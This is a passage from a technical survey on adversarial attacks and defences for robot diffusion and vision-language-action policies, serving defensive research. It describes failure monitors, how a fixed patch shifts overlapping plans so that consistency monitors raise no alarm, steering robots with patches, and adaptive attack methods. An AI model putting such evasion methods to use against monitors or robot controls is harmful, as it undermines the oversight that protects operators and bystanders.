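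Unfamiliar conditions cause many false alarms. When Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested real robots with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout unless the threshold had been set using successful rollouts from the same conditions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms by requiring both an unusual observation and uncertain actions, and still predicts 91 per cent of failures. Requiring only one of the two gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. It may also work better against attacks, because a perturbation could make the policy's actions wrong without making them uncertain.

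Newer monitors for VLAs have similar delays. *OGAM* (2026) checks whether the policy attends to the object named in the instruction. It detected 87 to 100 per cent of failures across four VLAs, including the discrete-token OpenVLA and the flow-matching π0.5, and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 per cent of successful rollouts. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds. The failures came from reworded instructions, and in most of those the monitor missed, the policy attended to the right object but failed to grasp it. The monitor might miss an attack that slightly shifts the apparent position of a can for the same reason.

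These delays are long compared with the time an attack takes to ruin a task. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that two seconds under a patch could make many long tasks unrecoverable, so an alarm after ten seconds would often let the operator stop the robot but not save the task. False alarms would also greatly outnumber attacks. If one rollout in 1,000 is under attack and 5 per cent of the others cause a false alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms for each attack.

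### Consistency monitors under attack

Jiang appears to have run the only test of consistency monitors on a diffusion policy under attack. The test covered TIDE and ACC, both simpler than STAC. TIDE compares each new plan with the average of the overlapping plans. ACC, from *VLA-FAIL* (2026), divides the difference between successive plans by the range of movement within a plan. Jiang rebuilt both from their published equations and set the thresholds on 500 rollouts without an attack. The table shows the percentage of attacked rollouts in which each monitor raised an alarm.

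| Attack | Task | TIDE | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations at two of every seven decisions | Can | 92 | 96 |
| Separate perturbations at every decision | Can | 98 | 98 |
| Separate perturbations at every decision | Square | 30 | 92 |
| Fixed patch in the scene | Can | 0 | 2 |

The patch cut the policy's success rate to 4 per cent, but the monitors almost never raised an alarm because the patch shifted all the overlapping plans by nearly the same amount. The monitors do detect perturbations computed separately for each decision, because these push the plans in similar directions but by different amounts. Jiang did not test STAC, but the distance $D$ has the same weakness if the similarity $k$ depends only on the difference between two plans.

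Rollouts attacked with the patch scored higher than clean ones in 85 to 96 per cent of comparisons on the Can task, but not high enough to cross the thresholds. Lower thresholds would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, and Jiang doesn't report how many.

Other monitors use more than the agreement between plans. *ActProbe* (2026) uses the consistency and size of the planned movements, and an attack that shifts all the plans in the same way can change their size. FAIL-Detect's main score depends on the observations, which attacks can change considerably, but the score sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images. *Detect and Suppress* trains a small classifier to recognise a patch from the internal representations of π0.5 and SmolVLA. This requires examples of attacks, and the classifier may miss other kinds of patch.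 An attacker who knows how a monitor works can also look for changes that keep its score low.

### Outvoting a few bad plans

Overlapping plans can also limit the damage directly. When a policy replans after every two actions, seven or eight plans usually cover each moment, and the robot commonly executes their average. A single corrupted plan can shift that average by any amount. Jiang instead takes the median of each coordinate, which stays within the range of the unattacked plans as long as fewer than half of the plans are corrupted.

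This raised success on the Can task from 33.5 to 67.5 per cent over 200 rollouts when three of every seven decisions were attacked. It also raised success from 51 to 69 per cent when two of every seven camera frames were blank. It made no difference against the fixed patch because the patch corrupted all the plans, and both methods scored 19 per cent.

The usual Can policy, as it stands, could not benefit from taking the median of overlapping plans, because at most two of its plans cover any moment and the median of two numbers is their average. Replanning every two actions instead of every eight would make more plans overlap, but it would require four times as many decisions.

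### A barrier around obstacles

Safety filters don't have to recognise an attack. Many use a control barrier function, a number $B$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the forbidden region. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, define $B$ as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle minus a safety margin. At every step $j$ of the plan, the filter requires

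$$B_j\ge(1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the gripper is 10 centimetres outside the margin, it may come 2 centimetres closer in the next step and 1.6 in the one after. The gripper can approach the margin ever more slowly but can't cross it.

A simple filter applies this condition only to the next action, which can lead to sharp last-moment corrections. English and colleagues apply the condition to the whole plan while π0.5 is still generating that plan by flow matching. After each generation step, their filter calculates where the planned movements would take the gripper. If a later position breaks the condition, the filter changes the movements just enough to satisfy it, and the policy continues from the corrected plan. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

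In a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, 82.8 per cent of rollouts with the filter had no collision and 81.6 per cent completed the task. With a filter for single actions, the figures were 77.9 and 68.1 per cent. Some of the remaining collisions may have occurred because the filter models only the gripper and not the rest of the arm. The obstacle positions came directly from the simulator, so the test did not measure how well the filter works when an attack targets the camera input.

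### Braking along the planned path

Steering the arm around an obstacle can take it to places that the demonstrations never covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) therefore keeps the arm on the path that the policy planned and changes only its speed. Its filter, PACS, repeatedly checks the next piece of motion together with the braking needed to stop the arm afterwards. It computes the space the arm could occupy and the space a person could reach in the same time, given limits on human speed. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the motion. Otherwise, it brakes using the last stopping motion that passed the check.

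For tasks that involve contact, the filter allows the robot and a person to touch if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. The limits were 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could trap against something, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the robot's moving parts have an effective mass of 3 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimetres per second.

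Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm, with 30 rollouts per row of the table. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of time the unfiltered robot spent outside the safety limits.

| Task | Action head | Success, no filter | Success, filter | Time outside limits, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | Diffusion | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion | 100 | 97 | 32 |
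| Taking a block from a hand | Flow matching (SmolVLA) | 77 | 80 | 41 |
| Putting a fork in a mouth | Diffusion | 63 | 63 | 85 |

Every unfiltered rollout broke the limits at some point, and no filtered one did. The mouth in the counted trials belonged to a printed face. On the sorting task, the policy completed only 43 per cent of rollouts with a control barrier filter, because the filter often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy could not recover. Braking does so little harm partly because the policies receive no velocity readings, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't make their inputs unusual.

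The check doesn't depend on why the policy chose a plan, so it should also work on plans caused by an attack. However, stopping the arm leaves the task unfinished, so an attacker who only wants to interrupt the work may still succeed.

### Which sensors can a filter trust?

The guarantee from Römer and colleagues assumes that the filter receives the positions of people and objects accurate to within a fixed error. If those positions come from the attacked camera, an attacker may be able to make a hand appear half a metre from its true position, and the filter would then let the arm hit it.

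The learned filter in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) keeps a diffusion policy from spilling the contents of a bag, a constraint that is hard to express as a distance. The filter takes the same camera images as the policy, so perturbed images reach both. A perturbation made for the policy might not fool the filter, since the two networks differ, but an attacker with a copy of both could target them together.

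A safety filter can calculate how far an attack could shift the estimated position and allow only actions that are safe for every position in that range. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) tested such a filter on a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. An attack that could change each pixel by 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway with it. The images had only 8 by 16 pixels, and the computation needed to prepare the filter grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The range of possible positions also has to stay small. If an attack on the can-moving robot could shift an obstacle's estimated position by 20 centimetres, the filter might have to keep the gripper 20 centimetres further from the obstacle, which could put the bin out of reach.

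Sensors that the attacker can't reach avoid this difficulty. The joint sensors give the arm's position without a camera, so a filter can cap its speed and keep it inside a fixed box around the two bins even if every image is false. The same readings can also show whether the policy locates the arm correctly. A force limit can stop the arm, but only after it touches something unexpected. To keep the arm away from a moving person, the filter needs a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner on its own connection.

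### Smooth motion towards the wrong goal

Suppose an attacker makes the robot set the can down on the table beside the second bin. The arm moves smoothly and hits nothing, and successive plans agree. STAC would probably raise no alarm, and a collision filter would have no collision to prevent. Operators have achieved this kind of control in simulation by steering robots with patches.

Sentinel's video check has a better chance of catching the attack, because it is based on what the robot has accomplished. If the check uses the attacked camera, the patch will be in its video too, though a patch made for a small policy may not fool the large vision-language model that Sentinel uses. Nobody appears to have tested this. The check also takes 14 seconds to answer, so the can might be on the table before the alarm.

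A rule about the task could prevent this error. The robot's computer could stop the gripper from opening unless it is above the second bin, using only the joint sensors and the bin's known position. The robot would then hold the can until somebody intervened. The rule wouldn't detect that the robot had picked up the wrong object, and it works only if the bin stays in the same place. If the bin moves from day to day and the robot has to find it by camera, an attacker can defeat the rule along with the policy.

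## How hard must a defence be attacked in simulation before it is believed?

A defended policy may have a high success rate under attack only because the attack was weak. The result is good evidence for the defence if the same attack defeats the undefended policy and the attacker has also tried to get around the defence. A weak attack is easy to overlook with diffusion policies because their long, random denoising process can make a standard attack fail even without a defence.

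### How a weak attack makes a policy look robust

Chen and colleagues compared six live attacks on the undefended transformer policy for Lift. Every attack had white-box access and a budget of 0.03. The attacks differed in how much of the denoising process the attack calculation covered, and in whether the attacker aimed to cause any wrong action or one constant movement. The last column gives the policy's success rate in per cent over 50 rollouts.

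| Calculation covers | Attacker's aim | Seconds per perturbation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full denoising process | Any wrong action | 70 | 100 |
| Full denoising process | Constant movement | 67 | 52 |
| Shortened process of 8 steps | Any wrong action | 6.5 | 90 |
| Shortened process of 8 steps | Constant movement | 5.8 | 24 |
| One denoising step at a time | Any wrong action | 1.8 | 62 |
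| One denoising step at a time | Constant movement | 1.3 | 2 |

The slowest attack was also the weakest. A defence that did nothing would still have shown about 100 per cent success against the attack in the first row.

An attacker who accepts any failure can still push the arm in one direction, so the best attack that seeks any failure can't be weaker than the best one that only pushes in one direction. But the attacks that sought any failure did less damage with all three calculations. Either the search missed better perturbations or it was maximising the wrong quantity.

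The full calculation is sometimes as effective as the other two. On Push-T, targeted attacks using any of the three cut the transformer policy's score from 75 to 11 per cent. A tester therefore can't know beforehand which attack will be strongest on a new task.

These attacks follow the gradient, which describes how the loss changes when each pixel changes. In gradient masking, a model gives an attacker no useful gradient even though harmful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces gradient masking to operations without a usable derivative, randomness, and long chains of network evaluations. An ordinary diffusion policy has both the randomness and the long chain.

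The update rule for denoising shows what the chain can do. Let $G_k$ be the effect of the observation on the action sequence at step $k$. Then

$$G_{k-1}=\alpha\left(I-\gamma\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial\mathbf{A}}\right)G_k-\alpha\gamma\,\frac{\partial\varepsilon_\theta}{\partial\mathbf{O}}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the images at this step, and the factor in front of $G_k$ rescales the contributions of earlier steps. If that factor increases an effect by 5 per cent per step, the contribution of the first of 100 steps grows about 125-fold by the end. The gradient then depends mostly on the noisiest steps and can change greatly between random draws. Chen and colleagues also suspect that this randomness made the full calculation do worse, but they did not test this separately.

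The choice of loss may have contributed too. The attack in the first row maximises the distance between the policy's plan and one good plan. A plan that grasps the block from another side can be far from that one and still lift the block, so a better search may only find more harmless changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) warns against losses of this kind, which don't reliably track whether the attack has succeeded.

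### The Lift policy that never failed

Chen and colleagues tested the convolutional policy for Lift against four whole-image attacks, one for each combination of type (fixed or live) and aim. The policy succeeded in all 50 rollouts under each attack. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93 per cent, so the policy clearly withstood these attacks. It may be robust, or the attacks may have missed perturbations that would have worked.

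Some of the evidence suggests real robustness. The same attacks defeated the convolutional policy for the Can task, so they can work on this kind of network. A second convolutional Lift policy, trained on demonstrations by a more mixed group of operators, succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time, while the success rate of its transformer counterpart fell to zero under the strongest attack.

However, all four attacks used the same noise-prediction loss, so they could all miss the same weakness. The encoder's features moved less for Lift than for Can, but this could mean either that the encoder is robust or that the search for a perturbation failed. Chen and colleagues did not include this policy in their tests of larger budgets and of transfer between policies. Kalra and colleagues' universal perturbation, with about twice the budget, cut another diffusion policy's success on Lift to 47 per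 cent.

The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that this policy withstands these four attacks at a budget of 0.03. To learn more, a tester could raise the budget until the policy fails. If it still succeeded when the attacker could replace the whole image, the attack might be faulty, or the policy might be using the arm's position readings instead of the images to lift the block. Running the policy on plain grey images would show which explanation is right.

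### Lessons from broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat models the defences' inventors had chosen.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but these were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended classifier. The defences' developers had often reused an adaptive attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

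Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does more harm than one that takes many.
- A perturbation computed on another model does more harm than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does no more harm.

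One of the broken defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80 per cent accuracy under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67 per cent against perturbations generated on another model, which was a warning sign. A better white-box attack then cut its accuracy to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone reached about 50 per cent, so adding the defence had made the classifier less robust.

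The tests on diffusion policies may show the same sign. In the Can task, Chen and colleagues' transformer policy failed more often under a fixed perturbation computed on the convolutional policy than under one computed on the transformer itself. With 50 rollouts each, the difference could be chance. But a white-box attacker can use either perturbation, so a tester should report the policy's lower success rate.

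A defence can show none of these signs and still appear robust only because its gradient is masked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise, as purifiers and randomised smoothing do.

### Testing a defended diffusion policy

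A policy and its defence may both use random numbers, and an attack that works for one draw may fail for the next. Athalye and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(\delta,r)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L(\delta,r_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $L$ the attacker's loss, and $r_i$ one draw of all the random numbers. For a purified diffusion policy, these numbers include the purifier's noise, the random starting sequence and the noise added during denoising. The tester has to average the losses, because averaging the plans could again mix a left route with a right one. They should then measure the harm with fresh random draws.

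Averaging an attack over a defence's random changes can greatly alter the result. One 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors attacked it using a small fixed set of these changes, which left an accuracy of 32.8 per cent. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the accuracy to zero.

The attack should also treat the policy and its defence as one system. Better attacks of this kind roughly halved the accuracy of classifiers protected by some purifiers. Wang and colleagues tested their patch detector against an attacker who knew its formula. When the defence includes a monitor, an attack succeeds only if the task fails or the robot does harm before the alarm stops it. If any part of the defence changes, the attack has to be redesigned.

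The tester should keep searching for stronger attacks until the policy's success rate stops falling. When Chen and colleagues ran the search in their live attack on the transformer Lift policy for five times as long, the policy's success rate fell from 94 to 66 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Their figure for this attack is therefore an upper limit on the policy's success rate against a longer search.

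Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer. If a live attack is too slow for a moving robot, that limit belongs in the threat model. In simulation, the problem with slow attacks is mainly that they tempt researchers to test less. At 70 seconds per perturbation, 50 rollouts with 50 decisions each would take 49 hours, compared with 54 minutes at 1.3 seconds.

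Perturbations made for other policies are a useful check, as are attacks that use only the policy's outputs and no gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the most harmful one for each image. A diffusion policy sometimes fails by chance, so this rule can exaggerate the attacks' effect. Suppose a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time and ten attacks have no effect on it. From a given starting position, it would succeed under all ten only 35 per cent of the time, and the tester would wrongly report a large effect. It is safer to choose the strongest attack on one set of starting positions and measure its effect on another.

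The search should also aim to make the rollout fail, not only to cause a large error in one action. In recovery tests by Wu and colleagues, errors as large as those caused by the patch did much less lasting harm, even when they all pointed in one fixed direction. Successive errors under the patch were similar in direction (their average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.37 under a random patch), but consistent direction evidently doesn't explain all of the harm.

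Kalra and colleagues point out that attacks on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, use those rewards to choose a perturbation. Policies trained on demonstrations have no reward signal, but a tester with a simulator can see whether each rollout succeeded and use that to choose among candidate attacks.

### Realistic changes to the scene

Even a thorough search covers only the changes that the threat model allows. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences against SHIFT, an attack that replaces the camera image with a realistic image of a different situation. In a driving simulator, for example, it can remove a pedestrian from a crossing. They tested reinforcement-learning agents in video games and driving simulators, but no diffusion policies.

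One version of SHIFT changes decisive objects but otherwise follows the real scene, and the other shows the agent an invented but coherent sequence of events. The table gives average scores over ten runs for agents protected by DMBP, which uses a diffusion model and recent images to reconstruct the true scene. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. Highway is a driving task with continuous actions, so it is more similar to robot control than Pong is.

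| Task | No attack | Older attack | Objects changed | Invented sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | −12.3 | −20.0 |
| Highway | 22.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The comparison on Pong is uneven because the older attack could change each pixel by only one brightness level out of 256. Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, provides a fairer comparison, though with another diffusion-based defence. The agent scored 29.0 points under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 levels, or about 0.06 of the full brightness range. It scored 21.8 when SHIFT changed objects and 10.6 when SHIFT generated a false sequence.

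These results show that a defence can handle small pixel changes but fail when the content of the image changes. They are weaker evidence that the defence withstands pixel changes. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 1 to 15 levels lowered the Freeway score only from 30.0 to 29.0, which is a warning sign of a weak attack. The pixel attacks also took about 0.02 seconds per image, a tenth of the time SHIFT needed with a five-step diffusion model, so they probably did not include the diffusion-based defence in their calculations.

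A similar attack on the Can policy could make the can appear 5 centimetres to the left of its true position. If the false image were perfect, a policy that reached to the left would be responding correctly to the image it received. Training the policy to ignore such a shift would ruin its normal behaviour, because the can starts in different places. A defence would need other information, such as images from a second camera, the force on the gripper, or earlier images.

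Sun and colleagues note that no existing attack changes the meaning of a scene while also fitting the preceding images and staying close to the true scene. An invented sequence drifts away from reality, so a single trusted view can expose it. A vanishing object can leave a break between images. In Freeway, however, two detectors that looked for unusual changes between consecutive images missed both versions of SHIFT, though they detected the pixel attack with the larger budget.

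SHIFT is hard to carry out because it requires control of the image stream. Nobody appears to have tried anything like it on a diffusion policy. A simpler first test could be to move the can in the images by known distances and record where the gripper goes and whether a monitor raises an alarm.

### What the common benchmarks measure

Most tests of attacks on robot policies use one of three simulated benchmarks. The table shows how many rollouts the attack studies typically use to calculate a success rate.

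| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Rollouts | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Pushing a block on a flat surface | Largest share of the target covered | 50 | Grasping and depth |
| Robomimic | Lift, Can, Square, Transport, Tool Hang | Share of tasks completed | 50 to 200 | Written instructions |
| LIBERO | Four groups of ten tasks with instructions | Share of tasks completed | 80 to 500 | Most choices that depend on colour |

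A success rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way after 50 rollouts, and by about 4 after 500. Push-T scores need particular care because they are based on the best moment of each rollout. A rollout keeps its full score if the block covers the target briefly and then slides off, and it scores above zero if the block starts partly on the target, even if the robot does nothing.

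Success rates at a perturbation budget of 0.03 are not directly comparable between LIBERO and the Lift, Can and Square tasks, because the images differ in size. The images in Wu and colleagues' LIBERO tests appear to be about 224 by 224 pixels, judging by the patch's dimensions and its share of the image. Under the same limit per pixel, they give an attacker about seven times as many values to change as the 84 by 84 images of Lift, Can and Square.

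Studies also place patches differently. Chen and colleagues laid theirs on the simulated table, where the cameras saw them from changing angles. Wu and colleagues pasted theirs at a fixed place in each image and made no claim about printed patches. A defence could do well in one test and badly in the other.

Several versions of LIBERO add natural variation. Wu and colleagues cite *LIBERO-Plus* and *EVA-VLA* (both 2025) among studies of visual and physical changes, and other researchers have varied the lighting or added obstacles. These versions help reveal false alarms and defences that overfit to one background, but they can't replace testing against an attack.

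A simulator can present two policies with exactly the same situation, but only if it restores the full state. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard saved states left out part of the gripper's controller, the latest observation and some details of the scene. As a result, a resumed rollout could begin with a different action, and some pixels differed by up to 198 of 255 levels. They corrected this and confirmed that resumed rollouts repeated the original actions exactly. Before attacking their policy, they also checked that it reached its published success rate, so that they would not mistake failures caused by a faulty installation for a successful attack.

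### Which results to report

The basic result is the policy's success rate in four conditions: with and without the defence, each with and without the attack. Reporting only the share of lost success that the defence recovers can hide a drop in performance when there is no attack. The test should also include a harmless patch of the same size as the adversarial one, as Wu and colleagues' results for undefended policies show.

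| Policy | LIBERO tasks | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 91.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 94.0 | 95.0 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 54.2 | 24.2 | 0.8 |

OpenVLA lost 53 percentage points under the adversarial patch, but it also lost 30 under a random patch. A defence that only helped this policy cope with unfamiliar objects could therefore appear to undo more than half of the attack's effect.

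Success rates are also a poor measure of physical harm. A trial counts as one failure whether the arm stops short of the can or sweeps it off the table. On the long tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the robot spent an average of 0.5 steps in contact with the scene without a patch, 3.9 with a random patch and 8.9 with an adversarial one. Studies could report contact, force and time outside the permitted area for successful rollouts as well as failed ones, since a robot can hit something and still finish its task.

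Testers should measure the false-alarm rate of a detector or monitor over whole rollouts, not just single images, and include rollouts with changed lighting, new objects and a slightly moved camera. They have to use the same threshold as in the attack tests, or they could report high detection at one threshold and few false alarms at another.

Delay includes both the time needed to compute each decision and the time between the start of an attack and an effective response. To measure the effect of a late response, Wu and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on situations that arise under attack and had it take over from the ordinary policy while the patch was still in view. When it took over one plan after the attack took effect, it completed 47.4 per cent of the long tasks and 88.1 per cent of the Goal tasks. When it took over after five plans, or two seconds, it completed 20.5 and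 39.3 per cent.

Ordinary adversarial training gave similar results, with 48.7 per cent on the long tasks after one plan and 21.8 per cent after five. The timing of the response mattered much more than the choice between these two defences, so a study that reported only one of the two delays would have given a very different impression of both defences. The test can't reliably rank them because it used only 26 starting situations for the long tasks and 28 for the Goal tasks, all of which the policy could still recover from.

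## What have trials on real robots shown, and why can simulation not replace them?

Trials on real robot arms show that a defence can recover a good part of the task success lost to an adversarial patch. Nobody appears to have run such a trial with a diffusion policy trained for a single task. The closest evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs) with flow-matching heads, and the attacker does not appear to have adapted the attack to the defence in any of these trials.

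Simulation can't replace trials on real robots because it can overstate the effects of both attacks and defences. Adversarial objects designed in a simulator had less effect on a real robot, although a printed patch had about the same effect on another robot as in simulation. The difference can be larger for defences. One version of encoder training recovered 64 to 81 per cent of the lost success in simulation but only 15 per cent on a real arm.

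### The trials so far

The table gives success rates in per cent. The number of trials is per condition, with all tasks added together.

| Robot and policy | Attack | Defence | Trials | No attack | Attack | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, OpenVLA (discrete tokens) | Patch | Consistency check | 20 | 95 | 25 | 80 |
| PiPER arm, π0 (flow matching) | Printed patch | Transferred encoder training | 400 | 68 | 20 | 46 |
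| Arm, π0.5 (flow matching) | Printed patch | Masks | 10 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Arm, SmolVLA (flow matching) | Spotlight | Varied lighting in training | 80 | 79 | 21 | 89 |
| ROKAE arm, OpenVLA (discrete tokens) | Printed patch | None | 100 | 65 | 10 | – |
| Fetch robot, reinforcement learning | Printed objects | None | 120 | – | 32 | – |
| Wheeled robot, flow matching | Digital patches | None | 20 to 40 | 100 | 0 | – |

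Wang, Li and Xu tested the consistency check, which compares where the policy sees the arm with where the joint sensors place it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested encoder training copied from other tasks. Lu and colleagues ran the trials with masks, and Watanabe and colleagues ran those with the spotlight. Training with varied lighting also raised success when there was no attack, so some of its benefit does not come from resisting the attack.

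The other trials had no defence. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked the ROKAE arm with a printed sheet 18 centimetres square, which a rigid support kept roughly facing a fixed overhead camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 per cent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 per cent at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attack had made OpenVLA fail 81 per cent of the time on average in simulation, compared with 88 and 92 per cent on the real arm, so there is no sign that printing weakened the attack much. The attackers used the model's internal data but needed to see only the beginning of a rollout.

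Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the Fetch robot in *Beyond the Patch*, and Yin and colleagues used the wheeled robot. The wheeled robot's success rate of 0 refers to the 40 attempts in which operators steered it to a different target.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested their SARF defence, which trains the encoder to preserve the policy's attention, on a PiPER arm. They ran 100 trials for each of three tasks and varied the camera's position and distance. A printed patch designed to draw attention away from the task cut average success from 72 to 23 per cent. SARF restored some of that success, but at difficult viewpoints the policy could still attend to the patch and fail.

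*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a demonstration rather than a success rate. While a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, the researchers placed a printed, natural-looking patch in front of the camera. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. Nothing else changed, so even this short demonstration is strong evidence that the patch caused the stops. It also shows that a real robot can sometimes continue its task after an attack ends, although freezing the arm does less lasting harm than making it knock things over.

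### Two defended arms in detail

Wang, Li and Xu tested a WidowX arm on picking up a yellow duck and putting it in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 under UPA, a patch that pushes it in wrong directions. With the consistency check running, the check raised an alarm in all 20 attacked trials and the arm completed 16 of them. The rise from 5 to 16 is too large to be chance.

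This agrees well with their simulations, in which the defended policy under UPA succeeded about 90 per cent as often as the ordinary policy did without an attack. On the real arm, the figure was 84 per cent.

The trial covered only one task and one patch, of a kind the check can catch. The main text doesn't say whether the researchers printed the patch or added it to the images by software. It also gives only one success rate without a patch, so the trial doesn't show whether false alarms make the real robot worse at its normal work. Attacks by attackers who knew about the check were tested only in simulation.

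A patch aimed at the duck instead of the arm would be a harder test of the consistency check. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes patches that attackers pair with a particular object. Moving a patch to another object redirects the disruption there, with no new calculation. The paper reports that printed versions also disrupted a real robot. Nobody appears to have tried the consistency check against these patches.

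Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 100 trials for each combination of task and condition. Their π0 policies controlled a PiPER arm using images from two cameras. They varied object positions, camera viewpoints and sensing conditions. Each defended policy received encoder changes learned on two other tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | No patch | Printed patch | Patch, transferred defence | Patch, trained on the task |
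|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 55 | 59 |
| Open a drawer | 70 | 22 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack a cube | 64 | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

The transferred defence improved the success rate on every task and more than doubled the average, but the robot still failed more than half the time under the patch. An attacker who recalculated the patch against the defended policy would probably cause more failures, as happened in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT.

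The simulated tests of π0 used the same three kinds of training, so we can compare how much of the lost success each one recovered. The table gives these shares as percentages. "One source" means encoder changes from a single other task or task group.

| Encoder training | Simulation, Goal tasks | Simulation, long tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 81 | 64 | 15 |
| Two sources combined | 91 | 80 | 53 |
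| Includes the tested tasks | 90 | 83 | 59 |

The single source ranked last both in simulation and on the real arm, but in simulation it looked adequate. An engineer with only the simulated results might well have used it alone instead of combining two sources. The tasks and viewpoints also differed between simulation and robot, so the table can't show how much of the gap between the simulated and real results comes from printing or from the camera.

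The attack was also stronger on the real arm. The printed patch cut π0's success rate by 70 per cent, compared with 47 per cent on the simulated Goal tasks and 60 per cent on the long ones. Some of this drop may have come simply from the presence of an unfamiliar object. The study reports no trials with a harmless printed patch to test this, and neither do the WidowX and ROKAE studies. In the simulations in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent.

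Zhang, Yang and colleagues also give no success rate for the defended arm without a patch. In simulation, training from a single source lowered π0's success rate by six percentage points on the Goal tasks and ten on the long ones, a larger drop than the combined defence caused. A similar drop on the real arm would matter to an operator whose robot already fails a third of its tasks.

### What "physical" means

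Studies use the word "physical" for quite different tests. Chen and colleagues placed their patches on a simulated table. Yin and colleagues used software to paste theirs into a real robot's camera stream, always at the same size and with exactly the intended colours, yet they still claim "physical realizability" for their attack. Their trial does show that an operator can steer a moving robot despite real delays and backgrounds.

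In the main results of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the column headed "Physical" refers to the data behind the patch. The researchers computed these patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots and then tested them in the LIBERO simulator, so the results measure whether patches transfer between models. Without access to OpenVLA's parameters, the attack made it fail in 79.3 per cent of these rollouts, compared with 86.0 per cent for patches computed on a model trained in simulation.

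A test of a defence against printed patches has to feed the policy images of the patch from the robot's own camera. The PiPER, ROKAE and Fetch trials meet this condition.

### The same objects in a simulator and on a robot

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested the same kinds of adversarial object in simulation and on a real robot. Each object had a surface pattern that drew the gripper towards it and away from the real target. The policy had a ResNet-18 encoder, like the one in the Can policy, and a wrist camera. But it learned by trial and error from rewards, output its movements without denoising, and only had to reach for a target. The study tested no defence.

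They chose solid objects because a wrist camera often sees a flat patch at a slant, which makes it look small and distorted. At 80 degrees from straight on, a flat sheet's apparent area is only about 17 per cent of what it is face-on. The table shows the percentage success rate of each kind of attack in simulation, with 500 rollouts per setting.

| Viewing angle (degrees) | Drawn to flat patch | Task failed, flat patch | Drawn to solid object | Task failed, solid object |
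|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 73 | 77 | 78 | 79 |
| 30–40 | 46 | 65 | 64 | 74 |
| 50–60 | 27 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
| 70–90 | 11 | 44 | 34 | 57 |

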